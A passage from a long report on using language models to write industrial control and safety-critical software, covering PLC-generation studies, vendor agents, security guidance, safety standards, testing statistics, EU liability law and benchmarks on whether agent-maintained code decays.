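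ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company that supplies control systems for power stations, refineries and waterworks, has published far better results. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to turn written plant descriptions into control diagrams. The model selects ready-made blocks, such as a valve controller or a level sensor with alarms, connects them and fills in their settings, so it writes little code from scratch. In the paper's fertiliser plant example, the diagram has to stop acid from flowing into a reactor unless the reactor is between 20% and 90% full.

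The ten plants in the main test are synthetic, although the paper's subtitle calls the study a "multi-plant evaluation". The researchers screened dozens of real customer documents, which they couldn't publish, then had a language model produce similar ones from textbooks and plant drawings. Experienced engineers checked that the results were realistic. The ten plant descriptions contain 65 sections, covering processes such as desalination, wastewater treatment and steelmaking.

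GPT-5 identified the right control strategy for all 65 sections. It made 98.6% of the connections those strategies needed and got 168 of 173 alarm settings right (97.1%). The five errors included alarm values that appeared nowhere in the description. One wrong alarm in 35 is good for a first draft, but a plant with several hundred alarms would likely have several wrong settings that someone would need to find.

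Koziolek and colleagues estimated that an engineer needs 86 to 128 minutes to build one section by hand but about five minutes to correct the generated version, a labour saving of 94% to 96%. Neither time includes checking that the logic does what it should, which they estimated takes a median of 43 minutes whether the diagram is generated or built by hand. Adding those 43 minutes to both times reduces the saving to roughly 63% to 72%. That would still be large, and most of the remaining work would be review.

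The results look so much better than PLCWorld's partly because the researchers didn't run the diagrams, but compared them with reference diagrams that experts had approved. They also left out much of the logic that joins the blocks, including timers and combinations of conditions, because there are many valid ways to write it. The score therefore doesn't reflect errors in the omitted logic.

The task was also easier. ABB's commercial blocks come from thoroughly tested libraries, so a model has fewer chances to make mistakes than when it writes a program line by line. The test did not cover start-up and shutdown sequences, whereas PLCWorld's tasks depend largely on doing things in the right order. When the simplified block library lacked a safety feature, GPT-5 sometimes devised its own logic or left the feature out.

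Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly checked the first explanation in *SemaPLC*. They rebuilt the same 65 sections as Structured Text projects, ran the generated programs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. With GPT-5.5 and the SemaPLC workflow, every program compiled. The programs scored 84.1 out of 100 on a test that only searched the text for the expected elements, but 65.4 on how they behaved. Across seven models, the average behaviour score was 52.2.

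These scores can't simply replace ABB's 98.6%, because the models wrote in a different language and the outputs had to match exactly, so a sensible alternative design could lose points. But the scores show that a program can contain nearly all the right parts and still control the process differently from how the engineers intended.

ABB has also tried Spec2Control on real projects, including a desalination plant and the water supply of an offshore power station that converts current for transmission. Koziolek and colleagues report the same quality for self-contained sections with a single control strategy and no sequences, but give no figures.

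### Agents that run their own programs

SemaPLC works much like a current coding agent. It loads a test copy of the program into a running controller environment, forces the sensors to chosen values, watches the outputs and fixes any faults. Any edit cancels all earlier test results, so the agent can't count a test passed by a previous version of the program.

In one refinery section, a low flow should set a controller to 500 and a faulty flow sensor should set it to 2,500, with the fault taking priority. The agent's first version set the controller to 2,500 in both situations. It still compiled because a compiler can't detect this error, though code review might have. The agent found the error when it simulated a low flow, then changed the line that selected the value and ran the tests again.

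Tu and colleagues tested how each kind of check affected programs written by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The behaviour score was 23.1 with no checks, 30.3 after the agent reviewed its program against the specification, 43.7 once it could also compile, and 54.1 when it could run the program. Even then, many of the programs that ran gave wrong values. Most of those errors appeared when the test pushed a sensor beyond its normal limits, and a plant depends on its control program most when something has already gone wrong. However, the tests may have contained more of these scenarios than normal ones, so the result doesn't prove that the error rate is higher in them.

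Outside researchers have had less success with SemaPLC. In PLCWorld it did no better than a single attempt. Chen and colleagues ran it with the much older GPT-4o and a strict budget, and it solved 45.85% of their tasks, while GPT-4o alone solved 72.76%. Both groups had to connect SemaPLC to a benchmark it was not designed for. Its acceptance checks were more reliable, and 69 of the 75 programs it approved in Chen's test were correct.

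No published study appears to have given the strongest models of late 2026 a full set of tools and run their programs in a simulated plant, so PLCWorld's 24.51% on hard tasks is best read as a result for one older model working without feedback. Running the program clearly helps an agent find errors, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much this would raise scores on hard tasks.

### What automation companies already sell

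Companies are already adopting these tools without such a study. Siemens has offered its Eigen Engineering Agent since April 2026. According to Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026), it writes PLC code and designs operator screens inside TIA Portal, the company's engineering software. Siemens says that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use the agent, and that it keeps refining its work until it meets "defined quality benchmarks". ABB is turning Spec2Control into a commercial product. KUKA, a maker of industrial robots, has built SemaPLC into its own engineering software, and its project teams report 45% less development time on average. KUKA's self-reported figure does not measure how many faults reached customers.

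These products are aimed at engineers, and using them is not vibe coding in the narrow sense if an engineer reviews the result. Control Design's *Vibe coding* (2025), a short trade-press article, nevertheless describes the practice as increasingly popular in controls engineering, without giving numbers. Buyers have little evidence of how reliable the tools are. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) points out that the vendors' coding assistants lack controlled evaluation datasets.

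Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, have built an assistant that puts generated code onto a physical machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The engineer has to start each stage separately, from discussing the program to generating it, compiling it and loading it into the controller. The list of signals was not enough for the model, so the researchers also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which way the belt ran and what a triggered sensor meant. Without that explanation, an assistant could easily repeat the mistake over X22.

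In Kersting and Benndorf's sample session, the engineer compiles the program and loads it straight into the machine. The worst likely outcome is that a disc goes into the wrong box. If the program controlled a chlorine pump, the engineer would first need to see it behave correctly on a simulator or test rig, because approving each stage doesn't protect against errors if the only evidence is that the code compiles. They acknowledge that judging whether the code works requires hardware tests or expert review, and they have not yet done a quantitative evaluation.

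Substations and water-treatment plants often run on decades-old logic whose source code has disappeared, according to *Trace2ST* (2026). The paper tests whether a language model can reconstruct the program from the plant's archive of sensor readings and outputs, which typically holds one sample per second. If a controller scans ten times a second, the archive contains only one scan in ten. When Chen and colleagues checked only every tenth scan, they missed 47 of their 157 faulty results. A reconstructed program could therefore match years of records and still behave differently from the original between samples.

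## Which systems are judged unsuitable, and on what grounds

The main safety standards for aircraft, industrial plants and cars do not forbid code written by a language model, and neither do the security agencies that have published advice on vibe coding. The standards rule out unexamined code wherever a failure could injure people, and the agencies want more review when a failure would be more serious. So whether a system is suitable for vibe coding depends on how much harm its failure would cause and whether anyone can check the code well enough beforehand.

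### What the security agencies advise

In *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to add review, testing and approval as risk increases. It places a prototype or an internal tool without sensitive data at the low end of the risk spectrum. Its example of higher risk is an authentication tool that handles secrets or personal information or supports critical infrastructure. The Centre also warns users not to take a model's agreement as proof that their code is secure.

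The clinic's booking system belongs high on this scale because it holds patients' details, but the manager may think of it as a calendar and place it near the bottom. A sliding scale works only if the person using it recognises the risk, and someone who has never heard of access rules may not.

In a blog post of 24 March 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that AI-generated code currently poses "intolerable risks" for many organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports. On the same day the agency's head, Richard Horne, urged security professionals to "seize the disruptive vibe coding opportunity". The two positions are compatible. Horne considers software written by hand "consistently vulnerable", so a tool that wrote secure code by default would be a great improvement, but Chismon doesn't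 think today's tools are good enough.

Chismon proposed six safeguards: models that write secure code by default, proof of where a model came from, AI review of all code whoever wrote it, fixed rules that limit what a program can do, hosting platforms that contain bad code, and automated upkeep of tests and documentation. The fixed rules and the hosting platforms would help the clinic manager most, because they work even if nobody can judge the code. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* quotes the blog's description of such limits as "known controls implemented in rules and code", as opposed to one AI restraining another. Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* presents these proposals for the industry as things that security leaders still need to press for.

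The firmest official statement on AI in industrial plants is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This applies to a model running in the plant, such as one that decides whether to close a valve, but not to a model that wrote the valve's program and has no part in running it.

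Some of the advice applies to coding agents. Where AI updates control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC want safety thresholds and points where a person can intervene. They also want operators to test AI systems away from the live plant first and to make suppliers disclose how their products use AI. For agents generally, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as suitable for automation.

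Defra, the UK environment department, allows its developers to use AI-generated code, but in its *Security* guidance it tells them to review the code for common vulnerabilities, scan it with an automated tool and take particular care over encryption.

### What the safety standards require

Safety standards have more force than this advice because a manufacturer usually has to meet them, or show something equivalent, before a regulator or customer will accept the product. Each of the three main standards classifies software by how much depends on it.

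| Standard | Covers | Levels, from least to most critical | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | E to A | How badly a failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | 1 to 4 | How far the system has to reduce the risk from the plant |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | A to D, above a grade for ordinary quality management | How severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could avoid harm |

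The level determines how much assurance evidence the developer must produce, meaning the documented requirements, reviews, tests and proofs that justify trusting the system. DO-178C has 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A, which covers software whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

Much of this evidence consists of links from each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. For example, a simplified rule might allow an aircraft's ground spoilers, the panels that help it stop after landing, to rise only when both main wheels carry weight. A reviewer must be able to trace that rule to the code and then to the tests. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition affects the result independently. This rule would need at least three test cases: weight on both wheels, on the left only and on the right only. The reviewer also traces the code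 back to the requirements, and any code that no requirement explains must be justified or removed.

A vibe-coded program fails this examination at the start if its only requirements are a series of prompts. Nobody can trace a rule that was never written down, and missing rules were the most common kind of flaw that Deng and colleagues found in their audit.

The standards also call for independent checking. For the most critical aircraft software, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. IEC 61508 expects an independent person to assess a level 1 system and an independent organisation to assess a level 4 one. A second conversation with the same model would hardly count as independent, since GPT-5.5 made the same mistake about a sensor in both a program and its checks.

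The rules about tools in all three standards come closest to settling whether generated code is acceptable. Engineers have long used generators that turn diagrams into code, so the standards already cover code that no person typed. Under DO-178C, a tool needs its own qualification if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Under ISO 26262, the need for qualification depends on whether a tool could introduce an error and how likely someone is to catch it. A tool whose errors are very likely to be caught needs no qualification. IEC 61508 puts any tool that contributes to the running program, such as a compiler, in its strictest class. The developer then needs either evidence that the tool works as specified or effective protection against its errors.

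A developer can therefore either establish that the tool is trustworthy or check everything it produces. Qualifying a language model would be very hard, since the same request can produce a secure program on one run and an insecure one on the next. That leaves checking all the output, which vibe coding in the narrow sense omits by definition. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, conclude that accepting generated code with minimal review offers "no path to certification" under any of the three standards. They don't reject all generated code, and their system, FORGE, tries to produce the missing evidence automatically.

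Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had language models write C++ for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Their process checked the code with static verification, tests and simulation, and they report that it met safety-critical requirements. This was a research demonstration of one function, far short of approval for a whole car, but it shows generated code going through the kinds of checks that ISO 26262 expects.

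The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Like the December 2025 guidance, this refers to AI inside the running safety system, so it doesn't rule out using a model to help write the code.

### Why testing alone isn't enough

Testing the most critical systems by running them and seeing whether they fail takes too long. That approach is reasonable for most office software, and it is much simpler than doing the paperwork.

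Suppose a program fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test has to last so long that a program with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
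|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

An annex to IEC 61508 contains the same figures. Its table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), lists 300 million failure-free hours for a level 3 system in continuous use and 3 billion for level 4.

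The argument is much older than vibe coding. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

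Butler and Finelli also examined the cycle of testing a program, fixing the bug and testing again, which is how coding agents work. In one of their examples, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the aviation target would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. This cycle is therefore good at finding frequent faults but nearly useless for finding the rare ones that matter most in an aircraft.

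After each fix, the count of failure-free hours also restarts from zero unless the developer can show that the change is irrelevant. This is a particular problem for vibe-coded software, which people change constantly because changes take so little effort.

A serious objection to these figures is that computers are now faster. An operator could run 10,000 simulated copies of a simple control program, each at 1,000 times normal speed, and accumulate 300 million hours of operation in 30 hours. But this would test the program only under conditions the simulator reproduces. If the simulated pump never sticks, the program's response to a stuck pump goes untested. The operator would also need a way to check whether every output is right.

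A developer can't get around the problem by generating several versions and using the majority output, either. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which people independently wrote versions of the same program. More than one version failed on the same test substantially more often than chance would predict. Versions from a single language model would probably share even more mistakes.

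Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that the formula is usually too generous, because software doesn't fail at a constant rate. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. They accept that a constant rate may be a fair assumption for simple logic that carries nothing over from one run to the next.

Because of such problems, the standards mostly regulate how people develop and check software. DO-178C doesn't let engineers infer a failure rate for software from the level it meets. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for a safety function as a whole, but for software it mainly prescribes methods, with stronger ones at higher levels. It also allows statistical evidence to some extent. It recommends probabilistic testing, and the annex with the table suggests a way to assess existing software by its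 record.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether good methods justify so much trust. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote in 1993 that even a team that achieved extreme reliability would not know it had done so until the software had been used a great deal. They thought the approach for airliners, which judges software on grounds other than a measured failure rate, fell far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that nearly 30 years later, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that met the aviation standard but failed to carry out its requirements.

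That is impressive, though pilots, maintenance and backup systems deserve some of the credit. Tudor's company also sells formal verification tools, which the paper recommends. The qualification about requirements matters too, because software can meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software, as specified, delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software was also following its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Professional teams wrote those requirements with extensive reviews, so a few sentences in a prompt are a poor basis for comparable systems.

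According to Daniels and Tudor, the EU's aviation safety agency told a meeting that it would not accept good development and quality processes as the only protection against a single error disabling the whole flight control system. They dispute the agency's reasons and point out that it based this position on a draft document it never formally issued.

### Five systems compared

The guidance, standards and incidents so far suggest five criteria for judging whether a system is suitable for vibe coding, though no official body has published a single test. The first is how severe a failure would be, which matters in all the standards. The second is exposure, meaning who can reach the system and how many people rely on it, which recurs throughout the Canadian advice. The third and fourth are whether a failure can be undone and whether anyone would notice it, and the deleted databases and the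 safety calculators show why these matter. The fifth is whether anyone can check the software well enough before using it.

| System | Worst likely failure | Can people undo it? | Would they notice? | Who can reach it? | Can someone check it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dashboard of household spending | A wrong total | Yes | Probably | Its maker | Yes, against bank statements |
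| Hospital rota | A ward without a qualified nurse | Only before the shift | An empty slot, yes; a wrong qualification, perhaps not | Hospital staff | Largely, against written staffing rules |
| Payment service | Theft of money or card details | Some payments, but not a leak | Often too late | Anyone on the internet | Only specialists |
| Water utility's alarm display | Operators miss a dangerous chlorine level | No, once people have drunk the water | No, a missing alarm looks like a quiet day | Control room staff | In part, by triggering test alarms |
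| Protective shutdown controller | An explosion or deaths | No | Not until the emergency | Few people, if isolated | Yes, by specialists, if the logic is simple |

A dashboard is a good use of vibe coding, provided it works on a downloaded copy of the data. The worst likely failure is then a wrong total. If its maker gives it the password to a bank account that can send money, it could also send money by mistake.

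**The rota** is acceptable as a draft, because a ward manager who knows the staffing rules can check and correct it without reading any code. The risk grows if the hospital lets the program publish shifts by itself, or if everyone assumes that somebody else checks them. The hospital also needs to know how it would fill shifts when the program is down.

**The payment service** is unsuitable for vibe coding by someone who can't judge the code. Attackers have a strong reason to look for faults, and some of the damage from an attack can't be reversed. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires custom payment software to be reviewed before release. A shop owner can avoid most of the problem by vibe coding the catalogue and sending customers to an established payment company's page to pay.

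**The alarm display** is the system people are most likely to misjudge. It controls nothing and may look much like the household dashboard, but operators act on what it shows and assume that no alarm means no problem. In August 2003, professionally written alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Operators worked for more than an hour without knowing that their alarms had stopped, while problems on the grid spread into a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The software's supplier, GE, said the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the formula above, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in a million per hour, or one failure every 114 years in each control room. At that rate, a few hundred control rooms could still have several failures a year between them.

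Vibe coding is therefore unsuitable for the main alarm display. A utility could use it for a second screen that summarises last month's alarms, as long as no operator relies on that screen to spot a live emergency.

**The shutdown controller** has the worst possible failure, so unread code is unacceptable. Yet it may be easier to check than the payment service. A typical one monitors a few sensors and closes a valve when a reading goes too high, and may have to act only once in several years. IEC 61508 rates such rarely used systems by their chance of failing when needed, and the annex's figure for level 3 is 30,000 successful demands. A test rig that could simulate one every ten seconds would take about three and a half days. Butler and Finelli likewise accept that testing can be feasible for systems that receive inputs very rarely and can be run quickly in tests.

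The simulated emergencies would have to resemble real ones, and the standard's other requirements would still apply. But a generated shutdown program of 50 lines, with a written specification, independent review and thorough tests, could more plausibly be approved than a generated payment service of 50,000 lines. Models can already write short control programs fairly well, as their results on PLCWorld's easier tasks showed.

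### Who is liable when it fails

European law generally places responsibility on whoever supplies or operates the software, whether or not a person wrote it. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Their main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when they will have to assess a product's security risks, document how they dealt with them, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

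A supplier that has never read its own code will still have to declare that the product meets these requirements. The Act doesn't cover tools that an organisation builds only for itself, or most services that run purely online, so it probably wouldn't cover the hospital's rota or the clinic's booking site. A separate law, the NIS2 Directive, requires larger operators in sectors such as health, water and energy to manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers.

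The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers harm to individuals and explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market or into service after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, and in some cases if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, so a hospital could in principle be liable for a tool that its staff built by prompting a language model.

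The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. If the clinic's booking system leaked patients' records, the main law that applied would be the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which makes the clinic responsible for keeping the records secure.

It is less clear how courts will divide responsibility between the person who wrote the prompt, the company behind the app builder and the developer of the model. Lovable puts the responsibility on its customers. Businesses can agree between themselves on who pays, but under the new Directive no contract can remove a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Courts have yet to decide whether an app builder counts as a manufacturer of the software its customers generate. In the US, product liability is mostly governed by state law, and courts have disagreed about whether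 software is a product.

### The case against a strict line

Critics of bans point out that existing software is poor. According to NCSC research reported by ITPro, defects per line of code have stayed roughly constant, while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. This implies that the number of defects doubles too. Most of this growth happened without vibe coding, so requiring generated code to be perfect would preserve a status quo that is already getting worse.

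Old systems could also benefit from AI. Chismon gives the example of using it to strengthen an ageing critical application that its supplier no longer supports. A water company with such a program might be safer with a carefully reviewed, AI-written replacement than with the original.

This argument is strong for ordinary business software. A rota tool should be compared with the spreadsheet it would replace, and spreadsheets can also fail badly, as happened when England lost track of Covid-19 cases. The argument is much weaker for software that already meets a demanding standard, such as an approved shutdown controller. The average quality of office software doesn't justify replacing that controller with code nobody has read.

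If prompting leads to ten times as much software, the defect rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the total number of defects level. A survey by Aikido, which sells code security tools, found that one in five security chiefs had suffered a major incident because of AI-generated code. Without an equivalent figure for human-written code, this doesn't show which kind of code is worse.

The other objection is that people will ignore a ban. In a blog quoted in The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*, the NCSC warns that if security staff don't get involved early, the technology will develop without them, as arguably happened with cloud services. The business incentive is strong, since some developers have reportedly rebuilt subscription products within hours. If a hospital forbids the tools, a nurse who needs a list of free beds may build one at home and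 enter patients' details into it.

No study seems to have measured how often bans have this effect, but the risk is plausible enough to influence policy for low-stakes tools. It doesn't justify relaxing the rules for a shutdown controller, because staff can't install one in secret. A hospital that gives its staff an approved place to build rotas and bed lists will at least know what they have built, and can keep those programs disconnected from the systems that control drug doses.

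## Whether code maintained by agents decays: the arguments and the benchmarks

In several benchmarks from 2026, coding agents do worse when they build on their own earlier changes than when they start from code that people wrote, mostly because they leave earlier mistakes in place. These results are much weaker evidence about decades of upkeep, because each benchmark covers between a few and a few dozen changes to a codebase, while the software that runs a water supply may need thousands.

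### Why software needs maintenance

Suppose a water company has an agent build its billing program. Over the next 20 years, the company will change its tariffs and replace its meters, and the database supplier will stop fixing security flaws in the version the program uses. Each time, someone will have to change a program that was working well. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites older research that puts maintenance at 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

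They also cite the laws of Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who observed decades ago that a program's quality tends to fall as people keep changing it. Human programmers leave technical debt too (shortcuts that make later changes slower and riskier). The dispute is therefore about whether quality holds up better or worse in an agent-maintained codebase, which AI agents repair and extend while people seldom read it.

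Whether agent-maintained code decays matters more for infrastructure because operators keep their systems for decades, sometimes long after the source code has disappeared. A program that an agent writes today could still be running in 2050, when perhaps nobody will remember the original prompts.

### The case for decay

Agents often add new code where a careful programmer would reorganise existing code. In the billing program, an agent might write the discount for low-income households into the invoice page, then copy it into the reminder letter and the phone app. When the discount changes, a later agent has to find all three copies. If it misses the one in the reminder letter, some customers get a reminder that shows a different amount from their bill. Tangled code causes a different problem. When one function does many jobs, fixing one of them can easily break another.

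Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, describe both problems from their own projects. When their code-analysis tool didn't display its results properly, they asked the AI to fix it. The AI rewrote parts of the program and added error handlers and debugging panels. Each attempt added hundreds of lines, but the fault remained until they read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program. In another project, the AI regenerated one service with a different login method, and the services that depended on it stopped accepting users. These are anecdotes from one group, and the paper doesn't report how many repairs went smoothly.

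In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program fits the world, which he called their theory of it. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part is as it is and see where a new feature belongs. Naur thought that documentation could never fully convey the theory. In his view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running.

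One of Naur's examples was a compiler that a second team set out to extend. The team had the complete source code, the documentation and advice from the original developers, but several of its proposals ignored what the design already offered and added patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The original developers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after others had worked on the compiler without them, the original structure was still visible but no longer useful. By Naur's standard, a program that nobody has ever read would count as dead from the start.

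Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, applied his idea to AI in early 2026 under the name "cognitive debt". She described a student team that could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but she concluded that they were struggling mainly because none of them could explain the design. Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, calls much the same problem "comprehension debt".

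### The case against

An agent can read in minutes a codebase that would take a new employee weeks, and it can reread it before every change. This is a good reply to the worry about staff leaving but a weaker one to Naur, because reasons are often missing from the code. An agent can find the line that sets a chlorine alarm, but unless someone wrote down the reason, it may have no way to learn that engineers set the alarm low because one sensor responds slowly.

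Tests can preserve some of this knowledge. Automatically rerunning all the old tests after every change will catch many regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* that protecting later maintenance depends on keeping the earlier tests passing, not on reviewing an agent's code for style or structure.

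Rewriting software also takes less work than it used to. Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer who has worked at Amazon and Google, argued in *Six New Tips for Better Coding With Agents* (2025) that software is now throwaway, because generating a new version is often easier than repairing the old one. Naur would have agreed in part, since he advised teams that had lost a program's theory to consider discarding the code and solving the problem afresh, although this took much more work in 1985.

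This argument is persuasive for a staff rota but less so for software that runs a plant, where years of operation reveal rare faults and engineers fix them one by one. A rewrite loses any fix that nobody recorded in a test or a specification, and it has no track record of its own.

Finally, later models may repair code that earlier ones wrote. If so, a company could accept some messy code now and have a better agent clean it up in 2028. This is plausible, since models have improved quickly, but the better agent would still need information about what the program is supposed to do.

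### A simple model of hidden faults

A small calculation helps to locate the disagreement. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from data. Suppose a program contains N hidden faults. Each change adds q new ones. Every existing fault also causes k more on average, for instance because an agent copies it or builds on it, and somebody repairs a share r of the existing faults. So with each change, the stock of faults changes by

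q + kN − rN

If r is larger than k, the number of faults settles at N = q ÷ (r − k), where additions equal repairs. Otherwise it grows without limit. The table assumes a program that starts with no faults, with q = 0.1 (one new fault every ten changes) and r = 0.01 (each change has a 1% chance of repairing any given fault).

| | k = 0 | k = 0.008 | k = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults after 3 changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
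| After 100 changes | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| After 1,000 changes | 10 | 43 | 319 |
| Eventually | 10 | 50 | No limit |

Storey and Gorman in effect worry that k is high and r is low, because people and agents who don't understand a program will spread its faults and fail to find them. Those who expect agent-maintained code to last think that tests and better models will keep r above k. If a model only makes fewer new mistakes, q falls but k and r stay the same. Halving q halves the level at which the number of faults settles if r exceeds k, but if k exceeds r, the number still grows without limit.

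Short tests can't settle the question, because the table's columns are the same after three changes and still close after 100. In practice, k and r would change over time, and the model counts a misspelt label the same as a wrong chlorine dose.

### How agents cope with their own earlier changes

Most coding benchmarks start every task from code that developers wrote, so they can't measure how an agent's earlier changes affect its later work. Pan and colleagues designed SWE-Maintain to isolate that effect. It uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 open-source Python projects. An agent makes the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own, with the same task and tests. Five agent programs, each tested with both GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 such pairs of runs.

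The agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. When success also required every earlier test to pass, the gap grew to 14 points, and it depended almost entirely on whether the agent's earlier work was correct:

| The agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Full success from developers' code | Full success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
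| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the 1.9% follows from the definition, since an old failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But judged on the new task alone, the agents in the same group also succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often. One case illustrates the effect that k represents in the model. An agent had to make a program accept text directly as well as from a file, but it split the text into lines and lost the line endings. For the next task, it read its own faulty code and reused the same method, so both features failed. The same agent got the second task right when it started from the developers' version.

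The second row is the best evidence against decay. Where the earlier work was correct, the agent's own code was as good a starting point as the developers'. But there were at most two earlier changes, and code that passed its tests could still cause failures later. In a scheduling program, one agent fixed only the lines its task used, whereas the developer had fixed the whole file. The agent's version passed the tests for two tasks in a row, then failed 8 of 10 tests on the third because newer code relied on the wider fix.

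The first row probably makes agents look worse than they would in a well-run project. The tests were hidden, so an agent couldn't see that its earlier work had failed. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, which a real customer would notice. Luna is also the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

Stronger models also have this problem. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 chains of related bugs. The models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the developers' earlier fixes were in place and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. Letting an agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference (36.9%), so lost context was not the main cause. Some agents changed too much code. One rewrote three files unrelated to its bug, and a later fix to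 two of those files failed all eight tests.

The share of chains in which every bug was fixed fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. This fits the SWE-Maintain results, because it suggests that an agent whose early fixes are right can usually keep fixing bugs, and that most of the decline in performance follows a mistake.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, the newest from early 2026, on longer sequences, with 98 larger pieces of work across seven projects. The models scored over 80% on separate tasks, but the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 38.03% when it worked through a whole sequence. The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, though they broke features faster than they repaired them.

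The harsh scoring exaggerates the fall for some purposes. An average task had about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. An agent that passed all 17 new tests but broke 17 old ones would score only about 50% for reliability, although 99.7% of the old tests still passed. That would be good work for a blog, but in a waterworks one of the broken tests might be for the chlorine alarm.

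### Duplicated and tangled code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the structure of the code as well as whether it worked. Agents built 36 programs from scratch and extended them, in a total of 196 stages. One program first had to search Python files for a piece of text, then handle more languages, then rewrite what it found. The agents received a description of each stage but never saw the tests.

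The researchers tracked two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, meaning those with more than ten independent paths through them. Every "if" or loop adds one path. To calculate a function's complexity, the researchers multiply its number of paths by the square root of its length in lines. A function with 12 paths and 100 lines scores 12 × 10 = 120. Four functions with 3 paths and 25 lines each score 15 apiece, or 60 together. A program made up of these five functions has an erosion of 120 ÷ 180, or 67%.

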